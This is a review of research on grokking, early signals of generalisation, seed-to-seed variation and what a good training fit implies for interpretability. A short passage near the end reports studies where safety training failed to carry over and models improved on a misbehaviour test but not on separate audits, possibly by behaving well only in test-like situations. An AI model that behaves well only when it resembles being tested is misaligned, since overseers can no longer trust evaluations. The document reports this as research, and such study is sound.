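Power and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to fill in the gaps in a division table. The network had about 400,000 weights. The arithmetic was modular, with numbers wrapping round at 97, so each of the table's 9,312 pairs of numbers has an exact answer. They trained the network on a random half of the table and tested it on the rest. They gave each number its own arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 12 comes after 11.

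Accuracy on the held-out half hardly rose above chance before step 100,000. The held-out loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it started to fall, so tracking it would not have predicted the later generalisation, and ordinary early stopping would have ended the run long before the network learned to divide.

When the amount of training data varied, the networks that fitted soonest tended to generalise last. On another table, which combined rearrangements of five objects, networks needed at least a quarter or so of the entries to generalise in the time available. Near that limit, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent, so removing five points would make it five to eight times as long. The time to fit stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and tended to shorten as the data were reduced.

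Networks trained on the operation $x^3+xy^2+y$ memorised the training entries but did not generalise within 100,000 steps, even when they trained on 95 per cent of the table. When a network first fits its training data, it can look the same whether or not it will generalise much later.

### Two components that shrink at different speeds

A loss with one fast part and one slow part is enough to produce such a delay. Take an invented example in which

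$$L_{\text{train}} = 0.99e^{-2t}+0.01e^{-0.002t}, \qquad L_{\text{test}} = 0.1e^{-2t}+0.9e^{-0.002t}.$$

The fast part makes up nearly all of the training loss but only a tenth of the test loss. The training loss falls below 0.02 at $t$ of about 2.3, while the test loss takes more than 800 times as long, until $t$ is about 1,900. In the very wide networks that Arora and colleagues analysed, errors in directions with small eigenvalues could be the slow part.

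Now imagine a second run in which the slow part never shrinks.

| Time | Training loss, first run | Test loss, first run | Training loss, second run | Test loss, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| 2.3 | 0.020 | 0.90 | 0.020 | 0.90 |
| 350 | 0.005 | 0.45 | 0.010 | 0.90 |
| 1,900 | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.90 |

When both runs have just fitted their data, their training losses differ by about 0.00005. The losses later separate, so someone still watching the last 1 per cent of the loss would see that the first network was still learning something. But a third run could have the same training loss as the first while slowly memorising a few wrong labels, without any improvement in its test loss. Amir (2026), in *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization*, proves that one cannot, in general, tell from training dynamics alone whether or when a network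 will generalise.

Amir also shows that a sudden rise in accuracy need not reflect a sudden change in the network. Suppose the correct output on every new example is 1, any positive output counts as right, and the network's output is $1-2e^{-0.002t}$. The output climbs smoothly from −1, but accuracy jumps from 0 to 100 per cent when the output crosses zero, at $t$ of about 350. Amir constructs a family of training runs in which the wait before accuracy rises becomes arbitrarily long and the rise arbitrarily short, although the model's features never change. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression and Gaussian processes, so it doesn't require a deep network.

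### Why the second stage can be so slow

One explanation involves the size of the weights. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) plotted loss against the overall size of a network's weights. The training loss is typically L-shaped, staying low at any size above some minimum, while the test loss is U-shaped and low only in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its data almost at once but generalise only after its weights have shrunk into that range. They used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from arithmetic tasks.

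In *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026) give a more general account that applies to networks trained with squared error and weight decay. They divide the possible inputs into cells around the training examples and split the error on new data into three parts. The first depends on noise in the labels and on how well the examples cover the true function. The second is the error in fitting the training examples, and the third comes from variation in the network's outputs within each cell. Generalisation is delayed if the fitting error becomes small before the variation does. Their theorem gives conditions under which the variation will shrink, including that training stays long enough near solutions that fit the data.

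This theory covers a broad class of networks, but it's hard to use for forecasting. Its conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a run that fails them may still generalise, and the first part of the error depends on the true function, which an observer doesn't know. The theory also assumes weight decay, but Power and colleagues used none in their million-step run. In their other experiments, weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalise compared with most other changes to training. It's less clear whether grokking requires some form of regularisation.

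### What the network builds during the wait

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed account of a network between fitting its training data and generalising. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of all additions modulo 113, using every training example at each step, then worked out how the trained network performed the addition.

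The network turns each number into an angle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. For a frequency $k$, the number $a$ has the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The input weights supply the sines and cosines of these angles, and the next layers combine them through identities such as

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the angles of the two numbers.

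Each possible answer $c$ then gets a score close to a weighted sum of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over five frequencies. When $c$ is the correct sum, all five cosines equal 1. With a single frequency, the highest-scoring wrong answer would get 0.998. But different wrong answers score highly at different frequencies, so the correct answer's total is clearly higher than any other.

Nanda and colleagues checked this by altering the network. Keeping only the parts of its output that belong to the five frequencies reduced the loss by 70 per cent. Removing the corresponding directions from the neurons' activity raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability.

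They then used the explanation to define two measures, which they applied to earlier points in training. Restricted loss is the loss when they keep only the five key frequencies in the output. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when they remove only those frequencies. Removing them should raise the loss much more if the network uses the addition method than if it has memorised its examples.

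During the first 1,400 epochs, training loss and excluded loss both fell as the network memorised. From then until epoch 9,400, training and test loss were flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network was building its method for addition and increasingly relying on it, even for examples it had already memorised. Test loss dropped suddenly between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed the rest of the memorised solution. The network had therefore largely built its method before test accuracy improved.

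*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a related account by Varma and colleagues. In this account, a memorising mechanism competes with a generalising one, and weight decay favours the more efficient of the two. The account correctly predicted that networks can also lose the ability to generalise after gaining it.

Nobody watching the original run could have used these measures to foresee generalisation, because computing them requires knowing which five frequencies the finished network will use. Nanda and colleagues also tracked how concentrated the weights were on a few frequencies, without specifying which ones, but this measure rose sharply only during the final phase. It also requires knowing that frequencies are the right thing to look for, and *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which studies other operations, notes that this form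 of the analysis is specific to modular addition.

Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are specific to one task and don't predict when the change will happen. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers still typically derive progress measures by studying the finished mechanism, then apply them to earlier checkpoints. The measures are therefore good evidence of how a network came to generalise, but not a general way to predict that one will.

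### Progress while the loss is flat

For a different task, theory suggested a signal that an observer can compute without first reverse-engineering a trained network. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) studied sparse parities, the family of tasks that includes Wen and colleagues' example. For example, each input might be a list of 50 numbers, each 1 or −1, with the label being the product of the numbers in three fixed positions. The network has to find the right three positions among 19,600 possible combinations, and a network that uses only two of them predicts the label no better than chance.

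In the main experiments every batch contained new examples, so the networks had nothing to memorise. Training and test error both stayed near 50 per cent for a long time and then fell quickly. Gradient descent does not appear to have been searching at random, because a random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately and none of a million training runs did.

Barak and colleagues show that, in the cases they could analyse, the average gradient is slightly different for the relevant inputs from the very start. Small steps in the right direction therefore accumulate while the error hardly moves. They tracked this with

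$$\rho_t = \lVert w_t-w_0\rVert_\infty,$$

which is the largest change in any one weight since training began. It grew during the plateau, in a pattern that differed visibly from training on noise. For one idealised network they also proved that nearly all the time before it solves the task passes with an error of at least 49 per cent.

Computing $\rho_t$ requires neither held-out data nor the three correct positions. But weights also move when a network trains on noise, so an observer needs a comparison run to know what kind of movement indicates progress. The reason to expect this measure to work also comes from an analysis of parities. When Barak and colleagues trained networks with weight decay on a small, reused set of examples, the networks did grok, fitting the examples first and learning the parity later. So hidden progress and grokking can occur in the same task, but a long plateau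 in the training loss isn't grokking.

### A forecast from the first 400 steps

Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, looked for a sign of later generalisation in the training loss alone. They trained transformers on half of the additions modulo 97, using a grid of learning rates and weight-decay strengths. In one run, training accuracy was close to perfect within 300 steps, while validation accuracy took about 7,000 steps to get there. They noticed that the loss oscillates in runs that later generalise, and measured the strength of the oscillations over the first 400 steps.

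Across the grid, this early measure showed a similar pattern to validation accuracy after 10,000 steps. If the relation is reliable, an engineer could abandon settings unlikely to generalise after about 4 per cent of the training. But the evidence is mainly a visual comparison of two charts, with no threshold or error rate. Larger learning rates increased the oscillations without directly producing generalisation, so strong oscillation does not guarantee that a network will generalise.

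Notsawo and colleagues also counted every network that generalised as a case of grokking, whether or not there was a long delay. Their signal may therefore identify settings under which networks generalise within 10,000 steps, but be a poor guide to how long a particular network will take. Applying the signal to a new run requires only a training curve, but interpreting that curve depends on having already trained a grid of networks and measured their validation scores. Notsawo and colleagues connect their result with Jiang and colleagues' finding that a slow start tended to go with better generalisation.

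### Warnings that come early but don't give a date

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, uses a more elaborate signal, the commutator defect, which measures whether the order of two training batches matters. Two copies of the network start from the same weights. One takes a step on batch A and then on batch B, and the other uses the batches in the opposite order. The defect is the distance between the resulting weights, divided by the lengths of both steps. It is zero if the gradients don't change as the weights change, and computing it requires only training data.

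Xu trained transformers to turn commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and to track how deeply brackets are nested. On the first task, 12 of 13 runs generalised. The defect rose sharply before generalisation in 11 of those 12, and never passed the threshold in the other. In the slowest run, the defect rose at step 3,000 and the model generalised at step 115,000, so 97 per cent of the training time up to generalisation came after the rise.

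The onset can come long before generalisation, but it is less useful as a warning because runs with the same onset can generalise at very different times. Two runs on the command task had the same learning rate and the same onset, at step 1,500, but one generalised at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. Three runs on the bracket task all had their onset at step 200 and generalised at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500.

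Xu reports a close mathematical relation between the length of the warning and the time to generalise. This is inevitable when the onset comes early, because the length of the warning is the time to generalise minus the time of the onset, so the two are almost equal. False alarms are also a concern, because in Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic the defect grew 30 to 50 times even in networks without weight decay that never generalised. The alarm requires both a tenfold rise and a minimum value, and those networks would meet the first condition.

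Xu's experiments that changed the training give better evidence that the defect is related to generalisation. Suppressing the parts of the gradient outside the main directions of training delayed or prevented generalisation on both tasks and on modular arithmetic. Amplifying the defect had mixed effects, including no effect on modular arithmetic.

In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) recorded the probabilities that a network gave to the correct answers on 100 training examples, and raised an alarm when a simple model of how these probabilities change stopped fitting well. The signal was stronger in a generalising run than in a non-generalising one about 93 per cent of the time. At their chosen threshold, the alarm fired in four of the five runs that grokked and in six of the twelve that didn't, so most of the alarms were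 false. The median warning time was 1,068 steps, with an interval from 142 to 2,426. On another group of random seeds, the same rule hardly fired.

### Forecasting with a known precursor

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, argues that researchers proposing a warning signal should report how early it comes, how often it is wrong, and how it behaves in runs where the ability never appears. Howe tested several signals this way on 466 grokking runs with modular arithmetic and handwritten digits. On the digit task, the overall size of the weights gave useful warnings in ordinary runs, but the median warning time fell to zero when interventions broke the usual link between weight size and generalisation. Thresholds fitted on one task did not work on the other. A signal that needed no labels gave 34,200 steps of warning in its first validation but failed on new runs, where it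 was mostly detecting the experimenter's intervention.

A more successful forecast used a known mechanism. Language models can learn to continue a repeated passage by finding where the current word last appeared and copying the word that followed. The component that does this, an induction head, normally relies on an earlier component that attends to the previous word. Howe trained 30 small transformers on an artificial language with the same settings but different random seeds, and recorded when each component formed.

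The previous-word component passed its threshold a median of 975 steps before the networks could copy, or about 15 per cent of the time they took to learn. Its timing closely predicted the order in which the 30 networks learned to copy, with a correlation of 0.977. The best threshold on the training loss predicted the order equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, when the change had practically begun. Howe fixed the rule in advance and tested it on 20 runs in two new settings. The predicted interval contained the actual time in 19 of the runs.

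The precursor can also appear when the ability never forms. Howe built another language in which attending to the previous word was useful for its own sake, then prevented the networks from learning to copy. The method raised a false alarm in all ten of these runs, but none once it also required an early sign of copying ability. The method therefore depends on knowing the mechanism, testing the network's behaviour and training many comparison runs, including some in which the ability cannot form. Howe notes that most abilities of concern in large models have no known precursor, and that developers of these models usually have only one run. Learning to copy is also closer to Barak and colleagues' parities than to grokking in the original sense, because the training loss improves at nearly the same time as the ability appears.

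### Do language models grok during pretraining?

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. The model sees most of the text only about once, so it doesn't keep training on a small set of examples it has already fitted. Li, Fan and Zhou argue in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) that a form of grokking still happens. They studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion weights.

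Li and colleagues counted a passage of training text as memorised once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. They measured generalisation on tests of mathematics, coding, common sense and specialist knowledge, after briefly training each checkpoint to follow instructions. To look for delays between memorisation and generalisation, they grouped passages by when the model memorised them and test questions by when its answers became consistently right, then paired groups with similar content. In each mathematics pair they show, the test score jumped well after the loss on the training text had levelled off, and the delay was longer for text memorised later. They call this "local" grokking because different groups go through it at different times.

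The jump is partly a result of the grouping. If we select questions because the model's answers became stable at a given step, their average score will tend to rise around that step. The delay is more informative, though it depends on how well the passages match the questions.

Li and colleagues monitored the change without test data by tracking the routes that inputs take through OLMoE. The model contains many small subnetworks called experts, and each input passes through only some of them, along a route called its pathway. After the model had memorised a group of passages, their pathways became more alike, and each pathway became smoother from one layer to the next. Across the four subjects, the distance between pathways correlated with test scores at −0.93 to −0.98, while training loss correlated with them at −0.07 to 0.79.

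Those numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Li and colleagues calculated them only from checkpoints after test scores had started their sustained rise. The rank correlations they report for pathway smoothness are exactly what four to six checkpoints would give if the two rankings agreed apart from one tie, so each subject probably contributed at most six checkpoints. Almost anything that changes steadily during training would correlate strongly with a rising score over so few points from a single run. The pathway measures can be computed without test data, but Li and colleagues needed benchmark scores to show that they track generalisation. The measures also apply only to models with experts, although Li and colleagues hope to find an equivalent for others.

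It's also doubtful whether this is the phenomenon Power and colleagues described. Because the model is trained on most text only once, its loss on a passage can already be low before it trains on that passage. Li and colleagues call this memorisation, but acknowledge that earlier work might have counted it as generalisation. In the division experiment, the training and test examples came from the same table, whereas this model is trained to predict text and then tested on different kinds of task. A delay could therefore mean that some abilities take longer to learn, or that a test requires several of them at once.

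*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) uses the term "grokking" more cautiously. It studies models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights on five kinds of grammatical judgement. Pretraining has no labelled training set for grammar, so the paper makes a substitute by splitting the test material according to the models' exposure to it during training. Accuracy rose first on the part standing in for training data, then on the rest. This is closer to the original comparison because both parts test the same skill, but the result depends on how well exposure stands in for training.

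*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) disputes that the late rise in accuracy marks a new way of reasoning. It tests transformers on questions that combine two facts, such as where a certain book's author was born. To answer, the network has to identify the author at an intermediate layer. Networks that had grokked did this, but so did networks that trained for fewer steps on data that included more of the combined questions. The same reasoning path formed early in training for facts that the networks had already seen in combination. The late improvement in these networks seems to come from applying an existing method to more facts, so monitoring only near the jump in accuracy would miss the method's formation.

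## From 2019: one training record, several possible rules

When a network groks, its accuracy on ordinary test data eventually shows that it has learned the rule. Question 3 concerns differences that ordinary test data never show, such as whether a network labels strings by their first or last digit when the two always match. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found that such differences can be very large even between networks trained in almost exactly the same way.

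### A hundred runs with nearly the same score

McCoy and colleagues took BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large body of text, and fine-tuned it 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run started from the same BERT weights. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting weights of the final layer, which turns BERT's output into an answer. On ordinary test sentences, pairs of the fine-tuned networks gave the same answer 93 per cent of the time on average.

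They then tested the 100 networks on sentence pairs designed to show whether a network uses grammar or a shortcut. The shortcut is to assume that one sentence implies another whenever it contains all the other's words. It fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Guessing would score 50 per cent. The table gives the networks' accuracies in per cent.

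| Test sentences | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| Subject followed by a phrase such as "behind the manager" | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| Passive sentences | 0 | 1 | 4 |

All the networks failed on passive sentences, so any single run would have revealed this weakness. When subjects and objects were swapped, a researcher with only one run could have concluded either that BERT ignores word order or that it often uses it. Even the best network was wrong on a third of these pairs, so the networks differed in how heavily they relied on the shortcut, and none had fully learned the grammar.

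### When the training data leave the choice open

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argued in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that this is a general problem. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. Those networks may behave very differently on other data.

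This differs from a more familiar failure, in which the training data favour the wrong rule. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around suspicious patches of skin before photographing them. A network trained on these photographs lowers its error by looking for ink, so every run should learn to do this and fail on photographs without ink. If identically trained networks fail in different ways, the data did not determine which rule they would learn.

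D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images it averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. Ordinary accuracy barely predicted which copies would do best on altered images.

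A larger network, pretrained on a much bigger collection of images, averaged 55.5 per cent on the pixelated images, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But on images with altered contrast, its standard deviation was 1.9 points, compared with 0.8 for ResNet-50. More pretraining improved the networks' average performance but did not make their results consistent on every type of image.

Ten networks that detected eye disease in retinal photographs also differed more in performance on images from a type of camera absent from their training data than on the ordinary test set. D'Amour and colleagues concluded that developers should test directly for any behaviour that matters in use.

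### Barriers between runs

The runs that McCoy and colleagues compared had similar test scores, but their weights held more information. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, compared the same 100 networks in pairs. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the weights of two networks, the mixtures

$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\theta_B, \qquad 0\le\alpha\le1,$$

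lie on a straight line between them. For some pairs the loss stayed low all along the line, while for others it rose in between, forming a barrier. Juneja and colleagues found the highest barrier on any stretch of each line, then grouped the networks so that barriers within a group were low.

This gave one group of 88 networks and another of 12. On sentences where the word-overlap shortcut fails, the larger group averaged 30 per cent and the smaller one 10 per cent. The larger group had not learned the intended rule either. Its networks tended to use a different shortcut, assuming that a sentence follows if it appears as a complete grammatical unit inside the other. The barriers therefore separated networks that used sentence structure badly from networks that mostly ignored it.

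Barriers in the training loss were also strongly related to the networks' behaviour, so the method can work without held-out data. This is the best evidence that training data can help answer question 3. But the method compares finished runs in pairs, and 100 networks form 4,950 pairs. Someone also has to test the networks on specially chosen sentences to find out which shortcut each group uses.

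A network's group may be recognisable before training ends. On a second task, spotting duplicate questions, networks near the middle of a group stayed there as training continued. However, RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but longer pretraining, showed no clear groups. Sharpness poorly predicted which shortcut a network would use.

### Two rules for asking a question

A more controlled experiment shows when the runs diverge. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions in an artificial language with a vocabulary of 72. Every training question fitted two rules: move the first auxiliary verb (a word such as "does") to the front, or move the main clause's auxiliary, as English grammar requires. For the statement "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does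 move?" and the second produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

The researchers trained 50 networks on each version of the data. All of them scored 100 per cent on ordinary test questions, and their training losses were similar. On statements where the rules give different answers, some networks' scores stabilised at either about 100 per cent or about 0. Others kept swinging between high and low scores, in some cases until training ended after 300,000 steps.

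With the original dataset, every network scored 0 on these statements when its training loss levelled off. Some began to use the grammatical rule only afterwards. Time to fit could not have revealed which networks were using that rule when the loss levelled off, because none were using it yet.

The composition of the training data was more informative. The networks also had to copy statements, which could have a clause inside the subject, like the one about the unicorn. The networks strongly favoured the grammatical rule when all the copied statements were of this kind, but no network learned it when none were. Mixtures produced both outcomes and more unstable runs.

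The number of different sentence structures among the copied statements also mattered. With fewer than 5, the networks applied the grammatical rule only to structures like those they had seen. With 5 to 20, many runs were unstable, and with at least 50, the networks reliably settled on the grammatical rule. Someone who already knew the two candidate rules could therefore have made a better forecast from the training sentences than from the loss. But candidate rules are much harder to identify for ordinary text than for a tiny artificial language.

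### How much random seeds usually matter

Changing the seed does not always make a large difference. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) took language models trained from three seeds and compared them on 34 grammatical phenomena, each under 96 configurations. On a score from 0 to 1 derived from accuracy, the median difference between the best and worst seeds was 0.020, though in a tenth of the cases it exceeded 0.160.

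However, that score makes differences below chance look small. Accuracies of 0 and 50 per cent are only about 0.07 apart on it, although a model at 0 is consistently following the wrong rule and a model at 50 per cent is guessing. The score would therefore understate much of the variation that McCoy and colleagues found.

Agreement between seeds also changes during training. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much models' next-word predictions differed. The predictions were nearly uniform at first, then quickly became more alike before diverging sharply. Larger models slowly converged again, but smaller ones never did. Predictions agreed most for common words and for function words such as "the".

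Models that perform alike can work differently inside. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), copies of Pythia-14M, a small language model, followed similar paths as they improved at resolving ambiguous words. But the attention heads (components that move information between words) most involved in the task were in different layers in different copies.

### Why no training record is enough for every kind of new data

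None of these experiments rules out that a better measurement of training would have revealed how a network would behave. Amir proves that no measurement can do this for every evaluation distribution, even if it records the whole run perfectly. The proof uses a linear model with two weights, whose output for an input $(x_1,x_2)$ is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$.

Suppose the training data are the input $(1,0)$ with target 3 and the input $(0,1)$ with target 4. The outputs on these examples are simply $w_1$ and $w_2$, so the total squared-error loss, with the usual factor of one half, is

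$$L=\tfrac12(w_1-3)^2+\tfrac12(w_2-4)^2.$$

Both weights start at zero. With very small steps, gradient descent moves each weight at a rate equal to its remaining error:

$$\dot w_1=3-w_1,\qquad \dot w_2=4-w_2.$$

The solution is

$$w_1=3(1-e^{-t}),\qquad w_2=4(1-e^{-t}),\qquad L=12.5\,e^{-2t}.$$

We can evaluate the model on two distributions, each with a single input, $(0.6,0.8)$ for A and $(-0.6,-0.8)$ for B. The correct label is "positive" in both, and the model is right if its output is above zero. The output is $0.6w_1+0.8w_2=5(1-e^{-t})$ on A and $-5(1-e^{-t})$ on B.

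| Time | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Training loss | Output on A | Output on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 2.53 | 1.69 | 3.16 | −3.16 |
| 3 | 2.85 | 3.80 | 0.031 | 4.75 | −4.75 |
| 5 | 2.98 | 3.97 | 0.0006 | 4.97 | −4.97 |

From the start of training, accuracy is 100 per cent on A and 0 on B. Training uses neither evaluation input, so the loss, gradients, weights and neural tangent kernel are identical in the two cases. Any forecast based only on these quantities must be the same for A and B, and therefore wrong for one of them.

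A single rule, $|3x_1+4x_2|$, fits the labels of all four examples. The model has learned $3x_1+4x_2$ without the absolute value, which agrees with that rule on the training data and on A but not on B. Training does not change the output at all on some inputs, such as $(0.8,-0.6)$, where it stays at exactly zero.

Amir's result rules out a signal that is valid for every evaluation distribution. It does not rule out statistical prediction when new data come from the same source as the training data, because the training examples are then a sample of the data the network will be tested on. The stability bound of Hardt and colleagues relies on this assumption. Only experiments can show how often signals fail under the changes in data that occur in practice.

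The missing information is how the training data relate to the evaluation data, and measuring the run more precisely would not supply it. Amir suggests an independent evaluation sample as one way to supply it. Cross-fitting, a relative of cross-validation, could also do so if suitable statistical assumptions hold.

One can also use evaluation data to bound how much a run could have helped. Building on work by Litman and Guo, Amir considers examples that a network initially gets wrong by a margin of at least $\gamma$. If training changes the network's outputs on the evaluation distribution by a mean squared amount $D$, the ones it corrects can make up at most $2D/\gamma^2$ of that distribution. With $D=0.01$ and $\gamma=1$, this is 2 per cent, so a network that started with 30 per cent of examples wrong by that margin would still get at least 28 per cent wrong, however low its training loss.

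### A language model that switches between answers

A model's behaviour can also change back and forth within a single training run while the loss looks steady. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested checkpoints from the 7- and 32-billion-weight versions of OLMo3, a family of open language models. In most of their tests, following a superficial pattern leads to a different answer from the one the task requires.

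| Test | Example | Answer from the pattern | Answer from the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive answers | Sums whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, then 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
| Repeated answers | Equations whose solution is always 83, then one whose solution is 16 | 83 | 16 |
| Flipped labels | Good reviews labelled negative and bad ones positive, then a good review | Positive | Negative |
| Surprising facts | Obviously true or false claims, then the claim that silver conducts electricity better than copper | False | True |
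| Intuitive answers | A bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more, so what does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 |

A sixth test gives the model roughly a hundred biographical facts about an unnamed historical figure, then checks whether it can supply further facts that it could give only if it has identified the person.

On one set of sums with successive answers, the 32-billion-weight model scored 81 per cent after training on 2.17 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), 0 after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. In the biographical test, it named one figure about 90 per cent of the time from 2 trillion tokens onwards, but its accuracy on the harder follow-up questions swung between 20 and 95 per cent at neighbouring checkpoints.

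Wen and colleagues call the switches frequent but do not give a count or a rate. They show them on every test, in both the OLMo3 and Apertus model families. The smaller OLMo3 model often kept to the pattern throughout training, while the larger one gave the generalising answer more often but still switched.

The pretraining loss did not show the switches, and accuracy on ten ordinary benchmarks was stable across training. The switches also appeared in the probabilities the models gave to the two answers, so they were not just a result of scoring each answer as right or wrong. One extra training step hardly changed the models' behaviour, even with a high learning rate. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the switching but did not remove it.

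The researchers also tried several measures of gradients and internal activity, including the similarity between different examples' gradients, which is closely related to gradient agreement. The average correlations with performance ranged from 0.35 to 0.56. These figures are inflated because the researchers chose the best layer for each measure after seeing the results, and a random measure treated the same way reached 0.4. On one dataset, gradient similarity correlated with performance at 0.40 in one layer and −0.95 in another. Someone without the test results would not have known which layer to use or whether a high value was a good sign.

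A switch can happen without the model losing an ability. The model's scores on ordinary mathematical problems remained stable, so it could probably still subtract when it answered 4. Training had given it both a way to do the sum and a tendency to continue the pattern, and the balance between them changed. Question 3 is therefore harder to apply to language models, which may learn several rules and use different ones at different times.

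The model also does not switch all at once. Across checkpoints, performance on two sets of film reviews with flipped labels had a correlation of only 0.43, and performance on reviews was almost unrelated to performance on sorting texts by topic. Monitoring one of these tests would therefore give little information about the others.

Wen and colleagues suggest that general methods compete with superficial ones for the model's limited capacity, and that recent training data determine which prevails. To test this, they continued training a checkpoint of the larger model on three selections of pretraining data, one chosen at random, one from data that had strengthened pattern-matching in the original run, and one from data that had strengthened generalisation. With random data, the model kept switching between the two behaviours. With each of the other selections, it showed the intended behaviour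 more consistently.

This is preliminary evidence from a single test, the sums with successive answers. The researchers had also used that test to choose the data, so the experiment does not show that the method would work without such a test. But it suggests that the switches depend on the model's recent training data, much as in Qin and colleagues' experiment the choice of grammatical rule depended on the training sentences.

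### Training for good behaviour

The same uncertainty affects alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend. Wen and colleagues chose two OLMo3 checkpoints, one that did consistently well on their tests and one that did badly, and gave both the same additional training, including 1,000 examples about safety. They then tried to get harmful answers from the models by writing the first few words of each answer. The first model resisted 53 per cent of the time and the second 21 per cent. The second had received more pretraining, so more training on the same kind of data had not made the safety training generalise better.

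In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, directly on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour. The models' scores improved on that test but not on separate audits. A model could fit such training by behaving well in general or by behaving well only in situations like the test. A higher test score cannot distinguish the two, because the test cases resemble the training cases, so the developers needed the audits to see that the improvement had not carried over.

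## What this means for interpreting networks that fit their training data

Interpretability researchers often start with a network that does well on its data and look inside it for the mechanism responsible. The evidence about training suggests an argument against assuming that they will find a general one:

1. A network can fit its training data perfectly by memorising them.
2. Training-time signals do not reliably show whether a network has done so.
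3. Therefore, the fact that a network fits its training data does not show that it contains a general rule for an interpreter to find.

### How much the argument proves

The first premise is secure, because Zhang and colleagues trained networks to 100 per cent accuracy on random labels. It establishes the conclusion by itself. The second premise matters because it rules out an obvious way to avoid that conclusion, which is to add that the network also trained quickly or had high gradient agreement.

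That second premise is only partly true. Several signals separate random labels from true ones, but they are much less useful for questions 2 and 3. Someone interpreting a single finished network, with neither a record of its training nor a comparison run, can't use most of these signals.

Held-out data provide better evidence than a good fit to the training data. If a network does well on new examples from the same source, it must compute something that carries over to them. Most networks that researchers interpret have passed such a test, but the test doesn't show which of several rules a network uses, or whether that rule can be stated briefly. A nearest-neighbour table also generalises, yet there is little to say about it beyond its stored examples and its distance measure.

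A network with perfect training accuracy may well contain a general rule, as did the arithmetic networks that reproduced wrong answers while adding new numbers correctly. The argument also leaves open whether interpretation fails on networks that memorise. That depends on what the methods find in such a network and whether an interpreter could distinguish that from a rule.

### What a memorising network looks like inside

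A network can represent more features of its input than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in a layer's activity instead of its own neuron. This is called superposition. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) showed that small networks can store individual training examples in the same way.

Each input was a list of 10,000 numbers, of which about ten were not zero. The network had to compress the list $x$ into a hidden vector $h$ of just two numbers, then reconstruct the list from it:

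$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Each of the 10,000 positions in the list is a feature, and its column in $W$ is the direction that represents it. With few training examples, these directions were messily scattered, but the hidden vectors of the examples were evenly spaced, so five examples formed a pentagon. With thousands of examples, five of the features formed a pentagon instead, and the network largely ignored the other 9,995. At dataset sizes in between, the structure was harder to interpret, and test loss rose and then fell as data was added.

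Henighan and colleagues measured how much of the hidden space each training example takes up. For example $i$, with hidden vector $h_i$ and the same vector scaled to length 1 written as $\hat h_i$, the measure is

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert h_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat h_i\cdot h_j)^2}.$$

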